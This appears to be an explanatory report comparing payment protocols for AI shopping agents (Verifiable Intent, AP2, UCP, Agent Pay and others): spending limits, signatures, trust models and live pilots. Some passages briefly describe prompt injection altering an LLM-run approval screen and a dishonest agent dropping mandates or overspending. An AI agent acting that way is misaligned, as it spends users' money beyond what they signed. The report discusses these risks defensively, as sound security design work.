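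A verifier can check most limits using only the records it receives and a clock. The budget and agent recurrence limits also depend on earlier purchases, so someone has to keep track of those purchases.

After three $70 purchases, the consumer in the PYMNTS example has used $210 of the $300 grocery limit. A fourth purchase of $90 passes because it brings the total to exactly $300, but the verifier must refuse a purchase of $100 because the total would be $310. An amount range with a maximum of $100 per purchase would have allowed the $100 purchase.

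AP2 doesn't specify who keeps the running total of spending. But it requires the credential provider and the network to evaluate every payment limit, so they need the purchase history. A grocery store can't keep the total because it sees only its own sales, and the agent shouldn't keep it because the budget is meant to restrain the agent.

This works best if all the payments go through one provider. AP2 lets a user list a card and a UPI account in the same mandate. Suppose the budget is $300 and the agent tries to spend $200 from each. Unless a provider that handles both accounts adds up the payments, the card network and the UPI operator will each see only $200 and approve it, and the user will have spent $400. VI avoids this problem by naming only one instrument.

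The budget rule in AP2 adds every approved payment to the total and does not subtract refunds. If the consumer returns $70 of groceries, that $70 still counts against the budget. The budget covers all purchases under the mandate and never resets, so a monthly allowance requires a new mandate each month.

For agent recurrence, AP2 offers seven frequencies, from on demand to annual, plus an optional maximum number of purchases. A purchase must be "sufficiently separated in time" from the one before, but AP2 doesn't specify how far apart monthly purchases must be. One verifier might accept orders on 31 January and 28 February, while another might reject the second because it came less than 30 days after the first. AP2's example allows 12 monthly purchases, but a VI mandate would expire after the first or second because L2 lasts at most 30 days.

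### Unknown limits

Developers can add new types of limit, so a verifier will sometimes receive one it doesn't recognize. Ignoring that limit and checking the rest would let more purchases through, but some could violate what the user signed. Suppose Ana signs a new type of limit that allows delivery only to her home, and Tennis Warehouse's older software ignores it. The agent could then send the racket anywhere.

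VI requires a verifier to reject any open mandate that contains an unknown constraint type, regardless of how strictly the verifier is set to check constraints. Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026) explain in *Verifiable Intent — environment.\* Constraint Family* that a limit the verifier can't evaluate leaves the agent's authority unbounded.

The drawback is that nobody can introduce a new constraint type gradually. A mandate that contains one fails at every verifier that hasn't been updated to support it, even if the purchase complies with the constraint. In AP2, the merchant or credential provider instead returns an "unresolved_constraint" error, and the user comes back to approve the final order. This doesn't help if the user is unavailable when the concert tickets go on sale.

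### Cents and dollars

AP2 defines the amounts in a range as whole numbers of the currency's smallest unit, such as cents for dollars. The sneaker mandate follows this definition, with $200 given as 20000. But AP2's own example of an amount range has a minimum of 10.00 and a maximum of 100.50, which are clearly meant as dollars. A program that accepts only whole numbers would reject these amounts. A more lenient one might drop the decimals and read the maximum as 100 cents, so a $75 purchase would fail.

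Mixing the units in the other direction is worse. If one program writes the $200 sneaker cap in cents, as 20000, and another writes the payment in dollars, a payment of $19,900 is written as 19900 and passes. AP2's documentation makes this mistake easy, since the readable version of the sneaker order gives the price as 199.0 while the encoded version gives it as 19900.

The budget limit is defined as a "number" with no stated unit, and AP2's example is 1000.00. If that means $1,000 but the verifier adds up payments in cents, the budget runs out at $10. Revka's version of VI uses whole cents for all amounts, including the budget, so a developer who moves mandates between VI and AP2 has to be careful with the units.

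### What Ana can't specify

Descriptive details such as color and size aren't enforceable limits in VI. In the sneaker example, the title in the user's mandate is "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", and the store's order adds "Women's 9". The order still passes because AP2's rule compares only product IDs. The size is enforceable here only because the store has a separate ID for each size.

A user who knows exactly which product they want can therefore control its color and size through the ID. For a request like "a light racket, preferably blue", the agent would first have to find every suitable racket and put their IDs in the mandate. The agent would then be choosing the rackets before Ana signs, and she would have to review the list, which wouldn't include a racket that went on sale the next day.

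AP2's examples of autonomous purchases show the same divide. One user asks for a particular pair of shoes when the price falls below $100. This request needs only a product ID and a maximum of 9,999 cents. Another user wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The vocabulary covers the number of tickets and the price, but "near the main stage" would require a list of acceptable seats. AP2 lets a merchant that is unsure about such a request bring the user back to confirm it.

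VI can't express a limit of $200 a month at grocery stores, although Pico gives that as an example of what it can do. VI has no category for grocery stores, so the user has to name each one, and its budget doesn't reset each month. The user also can't cap the price of each item separately. If Ana wants to spend at most $250 on a racket and $20 on balls, she can set a total of $270, but the agent could then buy a $265 racket and $5 balls.

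Neither VI nor AP2 has a limit for the delivery address, the delivery date or the right to return goods. The store's signed order in the sneaker example includes "30-day returns", but the user cannot require it. VI's open checkout mandate has an optional field for a summary of the user's prompt. This could preserve the words "preferably blue" for a person to read later, but VI has no rule for comparing the summary with the order.

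### Proposals for new types

Borthwick and Msebenzi propose a family of limits that depend on conditions outside the purchase. In their examples, mostly from finance, an agent might have a valid mandate to buy shares when the exchange has halted trading, or to pay from a cryptocurrency wallet that no longer holds enough money. VI's existing limit types describe the payment itself, so they don't cover either case.

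Under the proposal, the mandate names an outside observer, such as a service that reports whether an exchange is open, and specifies the key the observer uses to sign its reports. The agent must check a report before signing L3. The verifier must then get a fresh report, rather than rely on the agent's claim that the exchange is open, and check its signature and age. If any of these checks fails, the purchase stops before the verifier looks at the ordinary limits. In an essay for Headless Oracle, Msebenzi points out that a failed limit on the transaction may be negotiable, since a seller can quote a new price, but an agent can't negotiate with a closed exchange.

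These limits make the agent dependent on another company. If the observer's service is down, the agent can't buy, even if the exchange is open. Existing VI software would also reject any mandate with one of these limits, because it doesn't recognize the type.

Borthwick and Msebenzi published a new version on 27 August 2026 that also covers other mandate formats, with VI as the main example. It is an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted. *The verification.\* Constraint Family* (Krausz, 2026), also an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted, proposes a signed receipt containing a yes-or-no decision on whether an AI agent may act. Its October version covers agents' decisions in general, not only purchases.

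These proposals may suit trading agents, but they don't let Ana insist on a blue racket. Someone could define a color limit in AP2 by specifying a unique name, the data fields and how to evaluate it. But AP2 leaves the contents of the store's signed order to other protocols, so merchants would also have to agree on a field for color and on which shades count as blue. The verifier would then rely on the store's description of its own goods.

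## How Verifiable Intent fits AP2, UCP and other payment protocols

A VI record can show that Ana allowed her agent to buy a racket. The agent still has to ask the store for a signed order, obtain something to pay with, and deliver each record to the party that will check it. Other protocols cover those steps. In Google's design, UCP handles the order and AP2 handles the authorization to pay for it. AP2 also has its own signed mandates, which overlap heavily with VI's.

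### AP2 from 2025 to version 0.2

Google announced AP2 on 16 September 2025. Version 0.1 was an alpha release that extended Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between AI agents. It had three kinds of mandate. Google's forum post *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open and secure standard for agentic payments* names two of them, the intent mandate and the cart mandate. The third was a payment mandate for the card network and the issuer.

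Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce* describes how the intent and cart mandates worked. If the user was present, the intent mandate recorded the request and the cart mandate recorded the final purchase. If the user delegated the whole task, the intent mandate had to set out the rules in detail beforehand.

AP2 version 0.2 came out on 28 April 2026 and dropped the intent and cart mandates. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines only checkout mandates and payment mandates, each of which can be open or closed. Mandates are now divided by who has to check them, rather than by stage of the purchase as in 2025. The merchant gets the checkout mandate, while the credential provider, the network and the merchant's payment processor get the payment mandate.

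The 2025 version already allowed for delegated tasks, although Google presented payments without the user present as a new feature of version 0.2. Version 0.2 mostly added exact rules for the agent's key, the limits and the link between open and closed mandates. Verifiers also now receive closed mandates whether or not the user is present.

### How close AP2 and VI are

Mastercard published Verifiable Intent 54 days before Google released AP2 version 0.2, and the two designs have the same basic structure. Both use SD-JWT and put the agent's public key in the open mandates. Both also tie the payment to the order with a hash, and the hash fields have the same names.

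| VI | AP2 version 0.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate mode | Human present, or "direct" | AP2's sample includes a "cnf" key in the closed checkout mandate, while VI has none |
| Autonomous mode | Human not present, or "autonomous" | Lifetimes: AP2's samples last an hour, VI's mandates 24 hours to 30 days |
| L1 | User credential | AP2 can also work without one |
| L2 with limits | Open checkout and payment mandates | Names of the limits |
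| L3a | Closed payment mandate signed by the agent | In AP2 it goes to the credential provider, which may share it with the network |
| L3b | Closed checkout mandate signed by the agent | None in purpose |
| "transaction_id" and "checkout_hash" | Same names | None |

AP2 and VI probably developed together. The dates suggest that AP2 moved toward VI, but Google, which worked on both, describes AP2 as "helping to drive" standards like VI.

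AP2's sample user credential also looks a lot like L1. It contains the last four digits of the card number, a code for the card network and an ID for the credential. Its type is "com.emvco.dpc", named after EMVCo, and like VI it uses ES256 signatures.

Still, software for one doesn't automatically work with the other, since many of the limits have different names. A gateway between the two systems can't rename the limits because the user's signature covers their names, so the verifier's own code has to handle both sets of names.

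AP2 also requires an exact match on the mandate type, including the version number at the end. Its documentation is inconsistent, giving the required value as "mandate.payment.1" in the text but "mandate.payment" in the table of fields. A developer who copied the value from the table would produce mandates that a correct verifier rejects.

Google's term "AP2-compatible" therefore fairly describes VI's design, but it doesn't mean that the records are interchangeable.

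AP2 version 0.2 specifies its own signatures, key binding and checks on limits, so it now produces evidence of the user's intent, as VI does. VI mainly adds a rule for whose signature starts the chain, which AP2 leaves open. Kaushik says that AP2 defines how parties create and share the user's intent and VI defines how they prove it, but that description fit AP2 better in 2025.

### AP2's five roles

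AP2 divides the work among five roles. One company can fill several or all of them, and a company in any role can have a contractor do its checks.

| Role | Work in Ana's tennis purchase | Can it be an AI agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Drafts the mandates, finds the racket and assembles the order | Yes, normally |
| Trusted surface | Shows Ana the mandates and obtains her approval | No |
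| Credential provider | Checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token | Yes |
| Merchant | Signs the order and checks the checkout mandate | Yes |
| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the payment token belongs to this order | Yes |

AP2 counts any role that communicates through a language model as a potential attacker. A store can therefore have a chatbot that haggles with Ana's agent, but the code that checks the mandate can't be a language model. The trusted surface also has to be ordinary software. If a language model controlled the screen where Ana approves her limits, a prompt injection could change what she sees.

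According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the trusted surface could be a bank's app, a separate wallet, a phone's operating system, a browser, or an ordinary screen inside the shopping agent's app. The last option is the easiest to build, but it means the same company makes both the agent and the screen that is supposed to limit it.

Ana signed her limits on Monday. On Thursday, the purchase would go through AP2 like this:

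1. Tennis Warehouse signs an order for $267 and gives it to the agent.
2. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, both with the hash of that order.
3. The agent sends the payment mandates, open and closed, to Ana's bank. The bank checks the $300 limit and returns a payment token, possibly after sharing the mandates with the network.
4. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to Tennis Warehouse, which checks the items.
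5. Tennis Warehouse sends the token and the hash of the order to its payment processor. The processor compares that hash with the one in the payment mandate.
6. The processor and the store return signed receipts.

The fifth step brings together the two hashes that separate parties hold under VI. In AP2, the payment token can contain the payment mandate, so the processor gets both hashes.

According to AP2's documentation, signed mandates are often unnecessary when the user is present. If the trusted surface connects directly to the store's ordinary website, with no language model in between, existing e-commerce security is enough. So the case for signed mandates is much stronger for the racket Ana's agent buys on Thursday than for an order she confirms herself.

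### Who vouches for the user's approval

A signature on a mandate is worth little to Tennis Warehouse unless it has some reason to trust the key. AP2 offers two.

An outside issuer, such as Ana's bank, can give her a user credential in advance, and she signs mandates with its key. VI does this, with L1 as the credential. The agent uses OpenID4VP, a standard protocol for presenting digital credentials, to send the wallet a request containing the draft mandates. The wallet shows the drafts to Ana and returns the credential and the signed mandates together. The store trusts the bank to allow this key only in a wallet that asks for consent properly.

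If the company behind the agent is a trusted agent provider, Ana needs no credential. The company shows her the mandate on its own trusted surface and, when she approves, signs it with a key on its server. The store trusts the company's word that she agreed.

| | User credential | Trusted agent provider |
|---|---|---|
| Needed before the first mandate | A credential in the user's wallet | No credential |
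| Who holds the signing key | The user's wallet or device | The agent's provider |
| Whom the merchant must trust | The issuer of each credential | The provider of each agent |
| If the user switches agents | The same credential works | The merchant must trust the new provider |
| What could go wrong at the source | The issuer enrolls the wrong phone or accepts a bad wallet | The provider signs without approval, or the agent gets access to the key |

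AP2 calls the agent provider model simpler but lists as a drawback that merchants must establish trust with every provider. However, a store that takes cards from 500 banks and orders from 20 companies' agents would need to recognize only 20 providers under that model, compared with 500 issuers under the user credential model. A card network could reduce the number of issuers the store must recognize by vouching for the banks, as it already does when they issue cards. This may be part of why the user credential model suits Mastercard.

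The harder problem is that the evidence is weaker when the agent's provider signs the mandate instead of the user. Suppose Ana disputes the purchase and says she never approved a $300 limit. If her phone signed the mandate, the provider couldn't have made it without her key. But if the provider signed it, the only evidence of her approval comes from the company that may have to pay for the mistake. VI is supposed to free banks from relying on an operator's own logs, but the agent provider model partly brings that reliance back.

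The mandate is still better than a log because the merchant and the bank receive it when the purchase happens, so the provider can't rewrite it after Ana complains. But a dishonest or hacked provider could have signed a false one beforehand. AP2 requires the provider to keep the signing key out of the agent's reach and to prevent the agent from using it except through the trusted surface, but a merchant can't tell from the signature whether the provider has done this.

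AP2's sample sneaker purchase, with the $200 limit, uses the agent provider model. The open mandates are signed with "agent-provider-key-1", and the chain contains no bank credential or user's device key. An AP2 verifier that trusts the provider would accept the purchase, but a VI verifier would reject it at the first step because the chain has no L1.

An agent provider could also combine the two models by issuing user credentials itself. AP2 mentions a third possibility for the future, in which verifiers trust a user's passkey or hardware key directly.

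### The order that the merchant signs

UCP specifies how an agent adds items to a cart and what a store's order looks like, which neither VI nor AP2 does. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (version of 25 August 2026) describes how to carry AP2's mandates through a UCP purchase.

The store and the agent's platform each publish a profile listing the features they support. If both list the AP2 extension, it applies to the whole purchase, and neither side can switch back to an unprotected checkout. The store must then sign every version of the checkout it returns and refuse to complete an order without a checkout mandate.

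This stops a dishonest agent from dropping the mandates halfway through, but a platform can still leave AP2 out of its profile from the start. The two profiles would then have no AP2 support in common, and the purchase would proceed as an ordinary UCP checkout unless the store chose to refuse agents without AP2.

UCP's sample order is for two widgets at $25 each plus $4 tax, totaling $54. The store signs the whole checkout, including the items, prices and tax, and the platform must verify this signature before it shows the order to the user. Once the user has approved the order, or the agent has closed it within the user's limits, the checkout mandate contains the full checkout with the store's signature. The store then confirms that the signature is its own and compares the order's ID, items and totals with the current state of the sale.

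If the store raised the price of a widget to $30 in the meantime, its signature on the old order would still be valid, but the second check would fail, so the user would owe either $54 or nothing.

The signature has to survive a trip through several companies' computers, which is harder than it sounds. These two lines of JSON have the same meaning:

- {"price":2500,"quantity":2}
- {"quantity": 2, "price": 2500}

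They have different hashes, though, because their field order and spacing differ. If a payment processor's software read the first and stored the second, the signature would no longer match. UCP therefore requires everyone to convert the checkout to a standard layout, called JCS, before signing it or checking its signature. JCS sorts the fields and removes the optional spaces.

A verifier must also keep fields it doesn't recognize. If older software drops an unfamiliar field before checking the signature, a valid signature will fail the check.

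UCP sends the store's signature separately from the order, in the form "header..signature". Inserting the encoded order between the two dots produces a complete signed order, the kind AP2 hashes to get "checkout_hash" and "transaction_id". The mandates therefore commit to the exact text of the store's order as well as to the total.

UCP's design could expose Ana's spending limit to the store. The checkout mandate has its own field, but the payment mandate travels inside the payment token, which the store passes to its processor. In an autonomous purchase, the processor also needs the open payment mandate, which contains Ana's $300 limit. UCP's extension doesn't require encrypting the token. If the credential provider doesn't encrypt it or use an opaque reference instead, the store could read the limit that selective disclosure was supposed to hide. By then the store has already signed an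 order for $267, so it can't raise this price, but the next time Ana shops there, it would know she had been willing to pay up to $300.

### How a predictable signature could reveal the order

The store's signature normally keeps the payment network from working out Ana's order from its hash. But someone at the network might be able to get the store to sign the same order again.

To see the problem, suppose the store signs its orders with the toy RSA key from the $59 racket example. An order for one racket is always 41159, and its signature is always 2. Joined, they make 411592, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33, so every payment for one racket has 16 attached. An employee of the network could buy a racket, see the 16, and pick out other customers who had bought one. With only 33 possible remainders, there would be many false matches, but with a real hash a match would be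 practically conclusive.

Someone could do this for a store's hundred most popular orders and keep the hashes in a list. AP2 calls this a rainbow table attack, after the compact precomputed tables that attackers use to crack passwords.

The attack works because the toy signature is deterministic, so the same text and key always give the same signature. Ed25519, a popular signature method, is also deterministic. ECDSA, the family that includes ES256, normally mixes a new random number into each signature, so two signatures on the same order differ and have different hashes.

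AP2 has two conflicting rules about deterministic signatures on the store's order. The main specification bans them, listing ECDSA as an example of an allowed algorithm and Ed25519 as a banned one. The security chapter of AP2's documentation allows them if the order contains a random salt. UCP's developers noticed the conflict and point to an open issue on AP2's GitHub page, number 268, about settling on the second rule.

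The second rule seems better because it addresses the actual weakness. In UCP, every checkout has a unique ID, so two customers who buy the same racket have different orders. The network's employee can buy another racket but can't get the store to sign Ana's ID again. According to UCP, this makes any signature method safe, including Ed25519.

The first rule is also hard to enforce, because signatures made with a common deterministic variant of ECDSA carry the same ES256 label as randomized ones. UCP's sample code checks only the label, so it would accept a store whose signatures repeat. A store that signs with randomized ES256 and puts a random ID in each order satisfies both rules.

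The choice matters because some developers want to use a single Ed25519 key for everything. Under the second rule, the same key could sign both orders for AP2 and web requests for Web Bot Auth, a method for automated programs to identify themselves to websites.

### The move to the FIDO Alliance

The FIDO Alliance is now a forum for conflicts like this, having received both AP2 and VI in April. Google describes its contribution as a transfer of ownership. The FIDO Alliance more cautiously called the two designs an initial foundation that its members would review and develop further, and the contribution did not make either one a FIDO standard.

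FIDO's Payments Technical Working Group is writing the specifications for purchases by agents, while its new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group deals more generally with how users delegate actions to agents. The new group's chairs come from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. According to FIDO's announcement, the payments group is responsible for AP2 and VI, but AP2's documentation says work on AP2 is expected to continue in both groups.

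FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the payment specifications as under development and lists no drafts, and none appears to have been published by early December 2026. AP2's documentation still directs developers to its public GitHub repository for the latest version. Developers who want to build now have to use VI version 0.1 or AP2 version 0.2, and may have to change their code once the FIDO group decides on common names for the limits or on which kinds of trust to allow.

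EMVCo is working on a related problem, with a focus on card payments where the user's intent has to be managed over time. It took comments on its September draft framework until the end of that month. PYMNTS reports that the draft proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer where authorized companies could register a consumer's instructions and look them up later.

That differs from VI, where the agent carries the signed record to each party. A shared service could keep the running total for a $300 grocery budget, which a signed record can't do by itself. But it would add another central party that knows what people have told their agents to buy. The service could also store VI mandates, but EMVCo's draft is too early to tell whether it will.

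### Visa, OpenAI and Stripe

Visa co-chairs the FIDO payments group and OpenAI co-chairs the authentication group, but each company had already released its own protocol in 2025. The easiest way to compare the protocols is by what each one proves and to whom.

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with the internet company Cloudflare, in October 2025. An agent that Visa has approved signs its requests to a store's website. The signature covers the web address, a short time window and a number meant to be used once, and a label shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. The store checks the signature against the agent's public key to confirm that the visitor is an agent Visa recognizes and not, say, a program copying the store's prices. The agent can also pass along information that helps the store recognize the customer. But the signature is the agent's, so it doesn't prove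 that the customer approved a particular racket or a $300 limit.

OpenAI and Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, along with a feature for buying products inside ChatGPT. In the protocol's original form, the user confirms the order in the chat, and the agent's platform arranges a payment token limited to one merchant, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The merchant's payment processor can enforce those limits, but the platform sets them and the user doesn't sign the token.

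| Protocol | What it proves | To whom | Whose word it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI | The purchase is one the user signed, or is within limits the user signed | Merchant and network, each for its own part | The bank or wallet that enrolled the user's device |
| AP2 with a trusted agent provider | The provider confirms that the user approved the purchase or the limits | Merchant, credential provider, network and processor | The agent's provider |
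| Trusted Agent Protocol | The request comes from an agent Visa recognizes | Merchant | Visa |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The platform allowed a charge up to a certain amount at this merchant | The merchant's payment processor | The agent's platform |

Suppose Ana's agent goes wrong and orders a $267 stringing machine from Tennis Warehouse. With Visa's protocol, the store would see a genuine request from a recognized agent. With the OpenAI and Stripe protocol, the token would cover the payment, so Ana would have to catch the problem when she reviewed the order before confirming it. With VI in autonomous mode, the store would reject the order because the machine's product ID isn't in her mandate.

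VI does worse at the start of the visit because its records arrive at checkout, too late to help a store decide whether to let an unknown program browse its catalog. AP2 leaves identifying agents to other protocols, so a store could reasonably use Visa's to identify and admit the agent, and VI to check what it buys.

The OpenAI and Stripe protocol is more of a rival to UCP and AP2, because it also covers the cart and the payment. Its advantage is that it requires little of the user or the bank. No one has to issue a credential before the first purchase, whereas Ana can't use VI until her bank or wallet supports it.

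PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, since there probably won't be a single winner. The payment companies seem to be planning for that too. Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are working to make agent protocols interoperable, so that agent payments are simpler for service providers, agent platforms and marketplaces (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026).

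A gateway can largely translate prices, product IDs and payment tokens between protocols, because all of them have similar fields for these, but it can't supply missing evidence. If Ana confirmed an order in a chat and the platform requested a token for it, no gateway can turn that token into a VI mandate, because her phone never signed one.

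## Live payments: Mastercard Agent Pay and the Santander transaction

Mastercard Agent Pay, which lets AI agents pay by card, began in April 2025, almost a year before Mastercard published VI. It registers agents and gives them substitute card numbers. The payment that Santander and Mastercard announced in March 2026 used Agent Pay, as did earlier ones in Australia and New Zealand. All three came before Mastercard published VI, so they are mainly evidence that an agent can buy something over the card network.

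### From registration to approval

Suppose Ana's agent buys the $267 of tennis gear through Agent Pay, without VI. According to Digital Transactions, a payments trade publication, Mastercard identifies each agent individually before letting it use the network. PYMNTS's *Mastercard CEO Sees ‘Long Runway’ for Agentic Commerce* quotes Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, as saying in October 2025 that the company already had agents registered.

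The agent pays with an agentic token, a substitute for Ana's card number that Mastercard can match to her card. The tokens use the same system as contactless payments and the cards that online stores keep on file, according to Payment Expert's *Mastercard and Santander bring agentic payments into regulated banking* (2026). A token for Ana's agent should be useless to anyone else, so a thief who copies it from a store's database shouldn't be able to use it. Her bank can also cancel the token without replacing her card.

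Ana has to show that she is the cardholder. When Mastercard launched Agent Pay, it said this would involve biometrics on the user's device, such as a fingerprint or face check. It also promised a process for explaining agent purchases that a cardholder doesn't recognize, which could prevent some of the mistaken disputes that merchants complain about.

The purchase itself can go through the store's existing website:

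1. The agent signs its request to Tennis Warehouse's site, using the Web Bot Auth method.
2. The store's content delivery network, a service whose servers stand between a website and its visitors, checks the signature. It admits the agent and can block programs it doesn't trust.
3. The agent fills in the ordinary checkout form. In the card fields, it enters a token in a format that Mastercard calls a Dynamic Token Verification Code.
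4. The store sends the payment to its processor like any other card payment.
5. Mastercard matches the token to Ana's card and asks her bank to approve the charge.

Mastercard calls this a "no-code" approach because the store doesn't have to write any software. The store still needs a content delivery network that supports Web Bot Auth, and someone has to turn the check on. For stores that want more than the minimum, Mastercard's developer instructions include tests of whether the site validates agents' signatures and can read an ID token, which lets the store recognize the customer behind the agent.

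Ana's bank should learn more about the purchase than it would if the agent had typed in her card number. Mastercard knows that the token belongs to an agent, so it can tell the bank that software is making the purchase. Digital Transactions reports that Agent Pay's framework for merchants also includes data on what the consumer wanted, such as the contents of the cart and the transaction limits.

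### Where VI attaches

The user hasn't necessarily signed the transaction limit in Agent Pay's data. If the agent's operator reports that Ana allowed $300 when she actually allowed $200, a correctly formatted token won't reveal the error. With VI, the network could check the figure against a mandate that Ana's phone signed.

| | Agent Pay | What VI would add |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Registration with Mastercard and signed web requests | The agent's key in mandates that Ana signed |
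| Card | A token in place of the card number | A credential that ties Ana's phone to her card account |
| User | A biometric check on her device | Her phone's signature on the limits or the final order |
| Order | Cart contents as data | An order signed by the store, with its hash in the payment record |
| Spending limit | A limit as data | A limit that the network can check against Ana's signature |

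VI can't use the no-code route in full. An ordinary checkout form has fields for a card number, expiry date and security code, but none for a checkout mandate. The agent could send its payment record to Mastercard separately so that the network could check the $300 limit, but that record needs a hash of the store's signed order, and an unmodified store doesn't sign its orders. Miebach told analysts that any Mastercard merchant could take part in Agent Pay without significant development, but the same merchant would need new software for VI.

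In March, Mastercard promised to build VI into Agent Pay's programming interfaces within months, but it is unclear whether it has done so. In May, Mastercard's chief AI and data officer called VI a critical step toward a shared industry standard (Ulrich, 2026). On 10 June, Mastercard (2026) named VI as part of a new service called Agent Pay for Machines, writing that with it agents "can be recognized and transact with trust across ecosystems". Neither text says that Agent Pay's interfaces now accept VI records or gives a date for when they will.

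The June description is also a little odd because Agent Pay already recognizes agents through registration and Web Bot Auth. A VI mandate can show that Ana chose this agent, but not that Mastercard or anyone else has vetted it.

### What Santander and Mastercard disclosed

The best-known of the live payments is the one that Santander (2026) and Mastercard (2026) announced on 2 March 2026, in nearly identical statements. An AI agent started and completed a payment within "predefined limits and permissions", and the payment went through Santander's live systems. The statements have few other details:

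| Detail | What the companies disclosed |
|---|---|
| Date of the payment | None, only the date of the announcement |
| Country | None beyond "Europe", though the announcement came from Madrid and London |
| Product and price | None |
| Merchant | None |
| Maker of the agent | None |
| PayOS's part | It "supported the end-to-end orchestration" |
| Setting | A controlled environment, with live bank systems |
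| Status | A pilot, not a commercial rollout |
| Use of VI | None mentioned |

PayOS is a company that helps agents make payments. "Orchestration" usually means coordinating the systems involved in a payment, so PayOS may have connected the agent to Mastercard and the merchant. It may also have supplied the agent, but the companies don't say so.

Payment Expert writes that the payment took place "not in a test environment", while the companies describe a "controlled environment". Both descriptions can be accurate, because a bank can choose the customer, merchant and purchase in advance and still send the payment through its regular payment systems. But Payment Expert's wording could lead readers to think the agent was shopping freely.

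The pilot showed that Santander's systems could process a payment from an agent. It is very weak evidence of reliability, because even a system that failed nine times out of ten would sometimes succeed, and the companies don't say how many attempts they made. They also don't say whether the agent chose the product or only paid for it, or how the payment met European rules on authenticating customers.

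The companies call the payment Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent, and also "the first agentic payment carried out within a regulated banking framework". The second claim doesn't mention Europe, but it can't be true worldwide, because regulated banks in Australia and New Zealand had already taken part in such payments. Payment Expert reports that Visa had also completed hundreds of agent transactions with partners by December 2025, but doesn't say where. The Paypers, a payments news site, calls the Santander payment only "one of Europe's first".

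### Was it a VI payment?

The Santander payment probably did not use VI. Neither Mastercard nor Santander mentions using it, and when Mastercard published the specification three days later, it still described the link between VI and Agent Pay as future work. Mastercard and Google must have had working versions before publication, so Santander could have tried one. But a live payment with a major bank would have helped promote VI, so Mastercard had good reason to mention it at the launch.

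Santander's "predefined limits and permissions" could describe a VI mandate, but a bank or an agent platform can also set limits without asking the user to sign them. If Santander's limits were ordinary settings in a database, the pilot tested nothing specific to VI. The pilot and VI were announced only three days apart, and Getnet, Santander's business for processing merchants' payments, endorsed the VI specification at launch, but neither fact shows that the pilot used VI.

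### Australia, New Zealand and the United States

The payments in Australia and New Zealand came before Santander's. Electronic Payments International, another trade publication, reports that Australia's first Agent Pay transactions took place in January 2026 with a Commonwealth Bank debit card. New Zealand's first authenticated agentic transactions followed in February, with Westpac.

| Date | Payment or service | Network | Demonstration or service |
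|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Citi and U.S. Bank cards in the United States | Mastercard | Service, according to Mastercard |
| January 2026 | Commonwealth Bank debit card in Australia | Mastercard | First transactions |
| February 2026 | Westpac in New Zealand | Mastercard | First transactions |
| March 2026 | Santander in Europe | Mastercard | Pilot |
| July 2026 | CaixaBank, based in Spain | Visa | First transaction |

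After a first transaction with a bank's card, the bank's other customers may still not be able to do the same. In May, Ulrich wrote that Mastercard had expanded Agent Pay with live transactions for businesses of all sizes in Asia Pacific and beyond. That suggests activity well past the first few payments, but he gave no number. In his example from Australia and New Zealand, Mastercard was still "working with partners" on agents that would choose from a company's approved suppliers, place orders and start payments.

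Business purchasing may be an easier place to start than consumer shopping. Companies often already have approved supplier lists and spending limits, which are easy to write as constraints. They also have staff who check invoices.

The clearest case of a service for ordinary cardholders is in the United States. In October 2025, Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that Miebach had said U.S. Bank and Citibank cardholders could now use Agent Pay. He told analysts that the network's first agentic transaction had taken place "this quarter". Mastercard planned to enable its other US issuers in November and begin a global rollout in early 2026.

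Cardholders with an eligible card still need an agent that can pay with it. In a September 2025 announcement, which Fintech Gate republished, Mastercard said Citi and U.S. Bank cardholders would get access as companies like PayOS went live. In January 2026, *The new rules of the road for agentic commerce* (Fourez and Haymond, 2026) said Mastercard was still "actively working" with Microsoft to bring Agent Pay to Copilot Checkout, the payment feature in Microsoft's AI assistant. By March 2026, Agent Pay was part of PayPal's wallet, according to Payment Expert.

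By October 2026, personal agents from big technology companies had become popular, including Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. In *AI agents are shopping like never before*, Roberts (2026) describes Agent Pay as a tool Mastercard has rolled out that lets such agents pay retailers and settle parking tickets. Mastercard's chief product officer, Jorn Lambert, told Roberts that a year earlier he and others in the industry had expected agentic commerce to rest on MCP and ACP, two protocols that took some technical skill to use, an assumption that no longer held.

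If most agent purchases come from a few mass-market products, VI's success depends on whether companies like Meta and OpenAI build it into them. Endorsements from payment processors won't help if an agent never asks its user to sign a mandate.

CaixaBank's payment on Visa's network in July 2026 resembles the Santander pilot. CaixaBank (2026) describes it as the bank's first transaction by an AI agent, made with real card data and existing merchant systems, and says it confirms that such purchases are viable on current infrastructure. This supports the view that agents can pay over existing card networks, whether Visa's or Mastercard's.

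### Agent Pay for Machines

The tennis purchase was an ordinary payment, except that an AI agent made it. On 10 June 2026, Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines for payments that people rarely make, such as a fraction of a cent for a piece of data. Weiss (2026), in *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments*, gives the example of an agent buying data from a website a little at a time.

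On its product page, Mastercard explains the service with a coffee shop that wants to promote itself online:

1. The shop's agent finds providers of images, text, a domain name and web hosting, and presents a plan with an estimated budget.
2. The shop approves the plan and sets a spending limit. It can pay by card, with a line of credit or from a wallet of stablecoins, which are digital tokens that track the value of an ordinary currency. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain, records the authorization.
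3. The agent buys the services with vouchers, which the providers can check cryptographically without using the blockchain each time.
4. Each provider adds up its transactions and submits them for settlement, then gets the money in the currency it prefers.

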